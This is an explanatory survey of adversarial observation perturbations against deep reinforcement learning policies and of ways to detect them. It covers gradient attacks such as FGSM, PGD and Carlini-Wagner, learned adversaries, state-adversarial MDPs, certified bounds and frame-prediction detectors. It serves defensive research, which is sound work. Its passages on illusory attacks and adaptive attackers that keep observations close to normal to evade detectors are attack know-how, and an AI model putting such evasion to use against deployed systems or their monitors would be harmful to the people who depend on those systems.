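# Detecting adversarial observation perturbations against deep reinforcement learning policies

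## What is an observation perturbation, and what must a detector decide?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. The network acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions with higher rewards more likely. The trained network, called a policy, takes in an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, and returns an action. In 2017 two groups showed that an attacker can make a well-trained policy play badly by making very small changes to the observation. Such a change is called an observation perturbation, and the agent under attack is called the victim. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, argue that it may be impossible to make neural networks completely robust to such changes, which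 makes detecting them a natural goal.

### State, observation and policy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

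$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

An attacker who wants the victim to fail wants to push this number down.

In practice, the policy works from an observation $x$, which may contain less information than the true state $s$. For an agent that plays Atari games, the true state is the memory of the game emulator. The policy receives the last four screen images, because a single image would not show which way the ball in Pong is moving. The images are in grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes 28,224 numbers in total. For a two-legged walker in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in control research, the observation is a list of joint positions and velocities, 17 numbers in the usual version, and the action is a set of torques. The walker's observation and state are nearly the same.

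An observation perturbation changes the input to the policy but not the environment itself. The ball in an emulated game stays where it was, and a simulated walker's knee stays bent at the same angle. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that tampering at one step therefore affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the action the policy takes at that step. An altered frame that doesn't change the action does no damage, so it is less clear whether a detector should flag it.

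An out-of-distribution state is one that is rare or absent under the distribution on which the policy was trained, such as a walker flat on its back when every training run ended at the first fall. The observation of such a state is accurate, unlike a perturbed one. An opponent can learn to cause these states through its own moves, without tampering with the victim's observations, and researchers call this kind of opponent an adversarial policy. Schott and colleagues and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same term for a network trained to output perturbations. "Learned attacker" is a less ambiguous name for that network.

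### How a small change does large damage

An attacker free to replace the whole image could make the agent do almost anything, so researchers limit the attacker to a perturbation budget. The altered observation $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$, and the norm determines how the change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common choices. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number, so a limit on it still allows every pixel to change slightly. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance. The $L_0$ distance counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much. Work on policies also uses the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes.

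*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear function to explain why tiny changes can matter. Suppose an output $w^\top x$ has $n$ inputs, whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If an attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The $L_\infty$ size of the change is $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with $n$. With the 28,224 inputs of the Atari agent and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shift is about $28m$, as much as switching 28 pixels of average weight from black to white. The walker has only 17 inputs, so other things being equal an attacker has to move each one much further. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its signs do not line up with the weights and its contributions cancel on average. A detector of tampering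 therefore has to look for something more specific than noise.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of a loss $J$ with respect to the input and takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

For a policy, $y$ is the action it already ranks highest, so the step pushes the policy away from that action. Iterative forms, such as the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps and clip the result back into the budget after each one. The MI-FGSM variant adds momentum to steady the direction. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong decision. It minimises $c \cdot J(x') + \|x' - x\|_2^2$, where $J$ is a modified loss that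 is low when the network makes the choice the attacker wants, and the constant $c$ sets how much weight success gets relative to keeping the change small.

These attacks differ greatly in how much computation they need. By the rough estimates of Schott and colleagues, FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, PGD tens to hundreds, and Carlini-Wagner thousands to tens of thousands of backward passes. This matters when an attacker must keep up with a game in progress. A learned attacker does most of its computation beforehand, during training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes one such design, which first searches for the most harmful direction in the action space and then computes the change to the observation that pushes the policy that way.

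Researchers use norm budgets without claiming that they capture real threats well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but defends it because it is precise enough to test and because a system that fails there will almost certainly also fail against a less restricted attacker.

### The first attacks on trained policies

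Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM, an attack used on image classifiers, to game-playing agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the expected discounted reward of each available action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learn a probability distribution over actions directly. Because a policy that simply takes the maximum has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, they converted DQN's action values into probabilities, but only to compute the attack.

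The policies were so fragile that in many cases an $L_\infty$ attack with $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the agent's score by half or more. One step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so these changes vanish when the image is stored in 8 bits. An attacker would therefore need write access to the array of decimal numbers that the network reads, because altering only the screen or an image file could not deliver this perturbation.

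The $L_1$ version did the most harm for the same $\epsilon$. At that $\epsilon$, it can change roughly 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white, and in one Pong example it drew a fake ball below the real one. A person could see the change, but the victim missed the real ball and lost the point.

Policies trained with DQN suffered more than those trained with the other algorithms, especially under $L_\infty$ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is tentative, because Huang and colleagues tested at most three policies for each pairing of game and algorithm, averaged each result over ten runs, and had only one usable policy for Seaquest with A3C. The evidence for the vulnerability itself is stronger, since it appeared in every game and with every algorithm. Huang and colleagues suggested two possible defences, training on perturbed examples and detecting them at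 test time.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victim's network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and has to query the victim or develop the attack on a substitute. Huang and colleagues tested two black-box settings. In the first, the attacker knew the training algorithm and the network's architecture but not the random starting weights, and computed perturbations on another policy trained the same way. In the second, the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but on most games even the perturbations transferred across algorithms lowered scores significantly. With the $L_1$ budget, they were nearly as effective as the white-box version for most pairings. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports later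 work with the same pattern, in which attacks designed against DQN kept much of their effect on agents trained with other algorithms in strategy games.

What an attacker knows about the detector is independent of what it knows about the policy. A static attacker ignores the detector, while an adaptive attacker knows how it works and plans around it. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tests its detector against an attacker that is both white-box and static, because it has every weight of the policy but does not know that a detector exists.

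Carlini and colleagues (2019) describe an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography to machine learning: a defender should assume that the enemy knows the design, and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as freshly drawn random numbers. Earlier results on image classifiers support their view. Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but only because those attacks were weak. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks then succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

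### What a detector returns

A detector's simplest output is a label on each frame, tampered or clean. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, for example, measure the mean and standard deviation of their score during clean play, then flag any frame whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. They choose that number to give the false-alarm rate they want. A detector may also give one verdict for a whole episode, which lets it combine weak evidence from many frames but delays the answer. Or it may supply a replacement action, as Lin and colleagues do by feeding the policy a predicted frame in place of the suspect one. A replacement is needed when the agent must act at every step, as in the middle of a game. In other tasks, the agent may be able to discard the suspect frame and wait for the next.

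Many scores compare two probability distributions, such as the policy's action probabilities on two versions of the same frame. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and it equals the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event. Suppose a policy in Pong assigns probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to up, down and stay on one version of a frame, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on the other. The total variation distance is 0.7, and the $\ell_1$ distance that Lin and colleagues use is twice that, 1.4. Total variation distance also limits detection. Raising an alarm is an event, so whatever test a detector runs, its probability of an alarm on tampered observations can exceed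 its probability of one on clean observations by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations.

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how strongly, on average, a sample from $P$ speaks for $P$ over $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero only when the distributions match, has no upper limit, and depends on the order of the two distributions. In the Pong example, it is 1.37 in one direction and 1.20 in the other, using natural logarithms. It is more convenient when a detector runs for a long time, because the evidence from independent samples adds up.

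### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how well a detector performs. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of tampered frames that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean frames that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged frames that were tampered with. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, but the two rates do not, because each is calculated from only tampered frames or only clean ones.

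Lin and colleagues' Atari agents choose an action every four frames in games that run at 60 frames per second, or 900 times a minute. Even a 1% false positive rate would therefore produce about nine false alarms a minute. Suppose an attacker tampers with one observation in 1,000 and the detector catches 95% of those. In 100,000 observations, a little under two hours of play, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 tampered observations and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, would be real.

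| Share of frames tampered | Real alarms per 100,000 frames | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |

The detector is identical in all three rows. The last row matters because Lin and colleagues attacked half of all time steps when they drew their precision and recall curves, so we can learn little from them about precision when attacks are rare. They also counted only perturbations that changed the victim's action as positives. This is defensible because the others are harmless, but it makes their recall a different quantity from recall computed over every altered frame.

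If one frame in 1,000 is tampered with, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,050 for half the alarms to be real. Judging whole episodes instead of single frames does not by itself solve the problem. If a detector classified an episode as attacked at the first flagged frame, and false alarms occurred independently at the 1% rate, only about one clean minute of play in 8,500 would pass without an alarm. Real false alarms probably cluster, since consecutive four-image observations can share most of their content, so more clean minutes would pass. But clustering would also make it less effective to wait for several alarms in a row.

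## How is tampering with observations modelled as a decision problem?

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a formal model of how much reward an attacker can take from the victim over a whole episode. A detector's true and false positive rates don't measure this loss, only how often the detector judges a frame correctly. Much of the later work on defending policies starts from the SA-MDP.

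### The model

An SA-MDP extends an ordinary MDP with an adversary $\nu$ and a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is $s$. The adversary is a function that picks one of these states, $\nu(s) \in B(s)$, and the policy draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state $s$ and the action taken. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, $B(s)$ contains every state within $\epsilon$ of $s$ in each coordinate.

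Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary is deterministic, looks only at the current true state and never changes its rule. These assumptions fit FGSM and similar attacks on a frozen network, which compute the same perturbation whenever a state recurs. They also fit an attacker that strikes only in certain states, since it can show the agent the true state in all others. They do not fit an attacker whose choices depend on earlier steps of the episode, such as one that accounts for what a detector has already seen.

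In an SA-MDP, the adversary chooses the worst observation for the particular policy it faces. The agent also sees the state imperfectly in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), but there a fixed probability rule generates the observations. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the environment's transition probabilities may be the worst in some set.

### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

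Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own. Its "actions" are the states it may show, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The standard theory of MDPs therefore applies: a strongest adversary exists, and it has no need to randomise. The victim's value against it satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow:

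$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The false state $\hat s$ appears only inside the policy, while the transition probability $p$ and the reward $R$ depend on the true state $s$. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde V$ solves the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 69 passes are enough to halve it. This works only for problems with few enough states to list, which excludes Atari.

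### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, stay and move. Moving takes the agent from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. (The transition list in their appendix differs, but the values they compute fit the version described here.) The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time.

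Without an adversary, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, and it earns 100 from every start. With the adversary, it earns nothing. The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays where it should move, and shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so it moves where it should stay. The adversary can always trigger the wrong action in the same way against the six deterministic policies that stay in some states and move in others. The remaining two deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move".

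| Policy, under the strongest adversary | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

The first four rows are Zhang and colleagues' results, and the last two follow from the same equations. The adversary cannot affect a policy that tosses the same coin in every state, because its action probabilities don't depend on what it observes. From S1, the fair coin earns 50, while no deterministic policy earns more than 33.67. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any stochastic one. Deterministic policies also suffice when the uncertainty is in the environment's dynamics,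 as *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves for robust MDPs.

The fair coin is not optimal either. An optimal policy in the usual sense does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Here it would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from S2 and S3, so it would have to stay with certainty whatever the adversary showed there, including S1. But then it would also stay when the true state was S1 and earn 0, while the fair coin earns 50. No policy that depends only on the current observation can earn 100 from S2 and S3 and at least 50 from S1, so this SA-MDP has no optimal Markovian policy. Raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent better off if it starts in S2 and worse off if it starts in S1. A designer who knows how often episodes start in each state can still choose the policy with the best average.

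Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that such conflicts are rare in complex tasks. They prove that if an adversary can only show the agent states with the same best action as the true one, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that almost every state with a single best action meets this condition if the perturbation budget is small enough. The required budget can differ from state to state, so any fixed budget may fail near a boundary where the best action changes. The toy environment violates the condition because S1 and S2 have different best actions. Where the condition holds, the damage comes from errors in the neural network, so an agent that had learned the task perfectly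 would need no detector to protect its score.

### How much can the victim lose?

Zhang and colleagues (2020) also bound the loss. The bound uses the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities on the true state and on the worst state the adversary may show:

$$\max_{s}\big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)\big\} \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

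If no allowed observation changes the action probabilities, the adversary can do no harm, as with the coin-tossing policies. Otherwise, the bound is very loose for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of size at most 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. A total variation of 0.01 then allows a loss of 198, when the largest possible loss is 200 because values range from −100 to 100. To guarantee a loss below 10, the variation would have to stay under about 0.0005 in every state. The bound is much tighter for shorter horizons. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha$ is 182, and a variation of 0.01 limits the loss to 1.82 out of a possible 20.

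Some of the looseness comes from the method of proof, but much of it comes from the long horizon. If two action distributions differ by 0.01 in total variation, one can pair an attacked run with a clean one so that they choose the same action 99% of the time. The chance that they still agree after 100 steps is then 37%. Assuming the largest possible loss from the first disagreement onwards gives a bound of about 100, roughly half of the 198. The bound is less useful for a DQN policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the total variation is either 0 or 1. The theorem then guarantees no loss if the adversary can never change the action, but it gives no useful guarantee if the adversary can change the action in even one state.

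### Memory and alarms

The policy in an SA-MDP must choose each action from the current observation alone. It cannot reject an observation, raise an alarm or use earlier observations. In the three-state example, an agent that could see and remember its rewards would recover almost all of the reward. It would start by staying once. A reward of 1 would mean that it was in S2 or S3 and should keep staying, and a reward of 0 would mean that it was in S1 and should move once and then stay. This strategy earns at least 99 from every starting state, whatever the adversary shows.

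If a deployed agent receives no reward signal, it has to check whether its observations and actions are consistent. Suppose it follows the policy that is best without tampering and starts in S2. The adversary shows S1, the agent moves, and the adversary shows S1 again. Moving out of S1 never leads back to S1 in one step, so the second observation proves that someone has tampered. If the agent instead starts in S1 and the adversary shows S2, the agent stays and keeps seeing S2 for the rest of the episode, exactly as it would if it had started in S2. No test on observations and actions can distinguish these two cases, although the attacked agent earns nothing. Researchers call an attack illusory when the attacker creates this situation on purpose, by keeping the victim's observations statistically close to normal.

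### A learned adversary and policies with memory

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned the adversary's decision problem into a practical attack. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network to output a perturbation, which they clipped to the budget, and rewarded the network with the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker needs no access to the victim's weights or gradients, but must run the victim many times with access to the true state and the reward. In theory, the learned adversary is guaranteed to be the strongest possible only if training fully succeeds, so the measured scores may overstate what the victim would earn in the worst case.

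The tests of the attack used four simulated walking and running tasks in MuJoCo. The table shows the average reward of an ordinarily trained policy under the attack and, for comparison, under random noise and an earlier attack, Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa first estimates the value of the victim's actions, then searches for observations that trigger low-value ones.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
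|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The earlier attack made the Ant and HalfCheetah agents more or less stop, while the learned adversary made them run the wrong way. Testing a detector only against older attacks therefore leaves out the most damaging perturbations.

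Zhang and colleagues (2021) also studied a small grid world with no neural network, where the adversary could report any neighbouring cell. Under attack, the best policy for the unattacked environment repeatedly walked into traps. Because there was no network to introduce errors, the weakness was in the policy itself. If the adversary's rule is fixed, however, the victim faces a POMDP, in which an agent usually does better by using its history. A POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

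Exact solvers cannot handle the MuJoCo tasks, so the group trained policies with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. Memory alone did not help. On Ant, an LSTM policy with ordinary training scored −513 under the strongest of six kinds of attack. Training the policy and a learned adversary in alternation raised the score to 716, and adding a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's output raised it to 3,765, compared with 5,359 without an attack. Alternating training without memory reached only 33 on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the advantage of memory was small (2,485 with it and 2,170 without), and scores varied by well over a thousand between episodes. These results suggest that history helps a policy mainly once it has learned in training what attacks look like.

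### Recovering the true state

An agent can also use its history explicitly, to work out where it really is. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep a set $M_t$ of possible true states, called a belief. After each action the agent adds every state that its model of the environment allows next, then removes those too far from the new observation $\tilde s_{t+1}$:

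$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : p(s'|s,a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \,\cap\, B_\epsilon(\tilde s_{t+1})$$

It then acts pessimistically, choosing the action whose worst value over the belief is highest, $\arg\max_a \min_{s \in M_t} Q(s,a)$.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of numbered cells, and an adversary can misreport its position by up to two cells. The robot sees 10, so it must be somewhere from 8 to 12. After it moves one cell to the right, the range becomes 9 to 13. If it then sees 14, its true position must be from 12 to 16, and only 12 and 13 are in both ranges. The second reading, though false, narrows the robot's belief from five possible cells to two.

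A detector given the same readings would treat 10 as correct, expect 11 after the move, and raise an alarm at 14. Sun and Zheng's agent instead assumes tampering from the start and does not test for it. Its belief set always contains the true state if the attacker stays within the budget and the model of the environment is right, so an empty set could serve as an alarm only when one of these conditions fails.

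The exact calculation is impractical for large state spaces. For continuous states, Sun and Zheng train a recurrent network that produces a few guesses about the true state. For Atari, they use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones in small steps, and train it on frames from untampered play. When a suspect frame arrives, the agent adds a little noise, runs the denoising steps, and treats the resulting frames as its belief. Pixel perturbations usually create images that the game could never produce, and the method exploits this.

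In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the diffusion agent averaged 19.7 under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 15/255. An agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' (2020) robust method scored −20.8, though its training had assumed a much smaller budget. Sun and Zheng had trained the diffusion agent at only 1/255, so it generalised to much stronger attacks. Each average covers only ten episodes. Most of the gain in Pong came from cleaning the image. Against a learned attacker, an ordinary DQN scored 18.8 when the diffusion model cleaned its input, and an agent that was also pessimistic scored 19.3. Combining pessimism with the belief mattered much more in a continuous grid world, where the agent scored −71 with pessimism alone, 46 with the belief alone, and 176 with both.

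Recovery avoids false alarms because it needs no threshold, but it processes every frame, tampered or clean. Without tampering, the diffusion agent scored about one point lower than DQN in Pong and about five points lower in Freeway, where DQN scored 34. Denoising also slows the agent down. Recovery doesn't alert operators to an attack, so they don't know to look for the attacker. Xiong and colleagues (2023) combine the two approaches by detecting abnormal states and then denoising them.

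Sun and Zheng leave open how well their method would withstand an attacker who manipulates the belief. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to such an attack by generating false frames that fit the preceding history, which weakens the assumption that tampered frames look impossible.

### Robust training and certified bounds

Robust training aims to limit the harm an undetected attack can do. Guided by their loose bound, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a training penalty for the largest change in the policy's output that any allowed observation could cause. For DQN, the penalty favours networks whose preferred action stays the same throughout $B(s)$. In Pong with a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced an ordinary DQN's score from 21 to −21, while the robust version still scored 21. Training on attacked frames alone left the score at −21.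 On MuJoCo, the protection was partial and sometimes came with much lower scores in the absence of an attack. In the 2021 experiments, the robust HalfCheetah policy scored 3,632 without an attack and 3,028 under the learned adversary, whereas an ordinary policy scored 7,117 without an attack.

Good scores against known attacks do not rule out a better attack. One version of the robust Pong agent kept its perfect score under PGD, yet Zhang and colleagues could not prove for any of its actions that every perturbation within the budget would leave it unchanged. A certificate supplies such a proof. Some certificates cover single actions. Others give a lower bound on the reward for a whole episode, usually by policy smoothing, in which the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, describe how it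 works. The defender plays many noisy episodes and calculates a lower confidence bound $P$ on the probability that the total reward reaches some level. If the perturbations across the entire episode have a combined $L_2$ length of at most $\tau$, that probability under attack is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P) - \tau/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $P$ is 95%, the guarantee falls to 74% when $\tau = \sigma$, to 36% when $\tau = 2\sigma$, and to 9% when $\tau = 3\sigma$.

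The combined budget makes this test hard for image-based agents. The $L_\infty$ attacks of Huang and colleagues with $\epsilon = 0.001$ can reach an $L_2$ length of 0.168 on one observation of 28,224 numbers, and a combined length of 5.3 over 1,000 observations. To keep $\tau$ equal to $\sigma$, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 5.3 to pixel values between 0 and 1, which would make the game unrecognizable.

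Wang and colleagues report that the certified reward drops rapidly to zero as the budget grows. They introduce a training method that directly enlarges the certified budget, and claim up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend certificates to agents that also account for how variable their rewards are. They found that training an agent to avoid risk generally improved its guarantee, until the agent became too cautious. Their experiments use small problems such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, and their derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the initial state. Certified bounds are still advancing, but they cover either small tasks or small total perturbations.

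A defender can use a certificate to bound the loss from perturbations too small to notice, and a detector to look for larger ones. But smoothing can make detection harder, because it protects the policy by making clean and tampered observations overlap. For a single perturbation of $L_2$ length $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between them falls to $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$. At $\epsilon = \sigma$ this is 0.38, so the true positive rate of a test on one noisy observation can exceed its false positive rate by at most 38 percentage points. A defender who uses smoothing and a detector should therefore run the detector before adding the noise.

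## How can predicting the next frame reveal a tampered one?

In most Atari games, the last few frames and the agent's own actions almost determine what the screen will show next. A model that has learned the game can therefore predict what the agent should see, and a detector can compare that prediction with the frame the agent receives. Lin and colleagues introduced this approach for neural network policies in 2017, calling the predictor a visual foresight module.

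### From a predicted frame to an alarm

At each step $t$, a dynamics model $G$ takes the previous $m$ frames and the actions that went with them, and predicts the current frame:

$$\hat x_t = G(x_{t-m},\dots,x_{t-1};\ a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The model needs the actions because the same frames of Pong lead to different pictures depending on whether the agent moves its paddle up or down. The detector then runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the observed frame $x_t$. It raises an alarm if the $\ell_1$ distance between the two action distributions exceeds a threshold $H$:

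$$\|\pi(\hat x_t) - \pi(x_t)\|_1 > H$$

Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to the actions up, stay and down on the predicted frame, and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) on the observed one. The distance is 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.2, out of a possible 2. If the observed frame had produced (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), the distance would be 0.1, which an ordinary prediction error could explain. With a DQN agent, the detector must convert the action values into probabilities. A conversion that favors the highest-valued action more strongly turns small differences in value into large distances, so a threshold that suits one agent may not suit another.

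Comparing the predicted and observed frames pixel by pixel doesn't work well because the perturbations are too small. If an attacker changes all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 0.003, the squared differences add up to 0.064. If the predictor misplaces a four-pixel ball by its own width, and the ball differs from the background by 0.5 in brightness, the squared error is 2, about 30 times as large. A threshold high enough to allow for such prediction errors would miss the attack. Comparing the policy's actions on the two frames helps because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the policy, while a slightly misplaced ball often leaves the best action unchanged.

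The comparison also fails to detect tampering that barely changes the policy's action distribution. When two actions are almost tied, an attacker can change the agent's choice by moving the distribution from (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) to (0.39, 0.40, 0.21), a distance of 0.02. The detector would miss this, but if the action values are accurate, the agent loses little by taking its second choice.

An attacker who tampers with several frames in a row also corrupts the predictor's input. Lin and colleagues assume that this does little harm, because the attacker designed the perturbation to fool the policy, and the predictor is a different network with a different task. Huang and colleagues had already given some reason to doubt this assumption, since their perturbations often transferred from one policy to another. But a predictor differs more from a policy than two policies differ from each other,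 so only an experiment could show whether the perturbations would disrupt the predictor too.

### The Atari experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, they trained DQN agents from three random initialisations. To train the predictor, they recorded one million frames per game, or about 18.5 hours of play at 15 frames per second, while the agent acted at random 30% of the time. The random moves expose the predictor to situations that a good agent avoids but an attacked one may reach. They trained the predictor to look one step ahead at first, then three, then five.

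The attacks were FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, each with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The attacker struck at each step with probability 0.5. Lin and colleagues compared their method with three detectors designed for single images:

- Feature squeezing smooths the image with a small median filter and checks how much the output changes.
- An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal frames, so a poor reproduction suggests tampering. It had the same architecture as the frame predictor, without the part that handles actions.
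- The dropout detector processes each frame 30 times while randomly disabling parts of the network, and treats disagreement between the runs as a warning.

The precision and recall curves of visual foresight compared favourably with those of the other detectors across the five games and the different attacks, but the evaluation suited the method. Lin and colleagues left failed attacks out of the positives because they thought including them could make the results look unreasonably good. But excluding them selects the frames on which their own detector's score should be high, since that score measures changes in the action distribution. An autoencoder, which detects unnatural pixels, got no credit for flagging a perturbation that left the action unchanged.

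In a separate test, Lin and colleagues examined the worry about corrupted history. They attacked 200 consecutive frames at a time, with breaks in between, and plotted the distance between the action distributions in three games. After the first $m$ frames of each attack, the predictor received only tampered frames, yet the distance still tracked the periods of attack. The plots support the assumption for these three attacks, but they show a single trial per game and give no error rates.

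### Acting on the predicted frame

When the detector raises an alarm, the agent can ignore the observed frame and use the predicted frame $\hat x_t$ instead, taking its action from $\pi(\hat x_t)$. Lin and colleagues call this action suggestion. They varied the share of attacked steps from none to all and averaged the rewards over five trials per game. The agents kept performing well even when the attacker tampered with a large share of the steps. Agents that took a random action at each alarm did not, so the benefit came from the prediction as well as from rejecting the tampered frame.

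Action suggestion makes false alarms much less harmful to the agent. If the predicted frame is accurate, the agent will probably choose the same action from it as from the real frame, so even frequent false alarms might hardly affect its score. They would still make the alarm useless to a human operator who wants to know whether someone is attacking the system.

How well the detector works depends on the quality of its predictor. In Pong, Lin and colleagues ran the detector with six versions of the predictor, saved after between 40,000 and 640,000 training iterations. With versions that had a lower mean squared error, the detector achieved a higher mean average precision, which summarises a precision-recall curve in one number.

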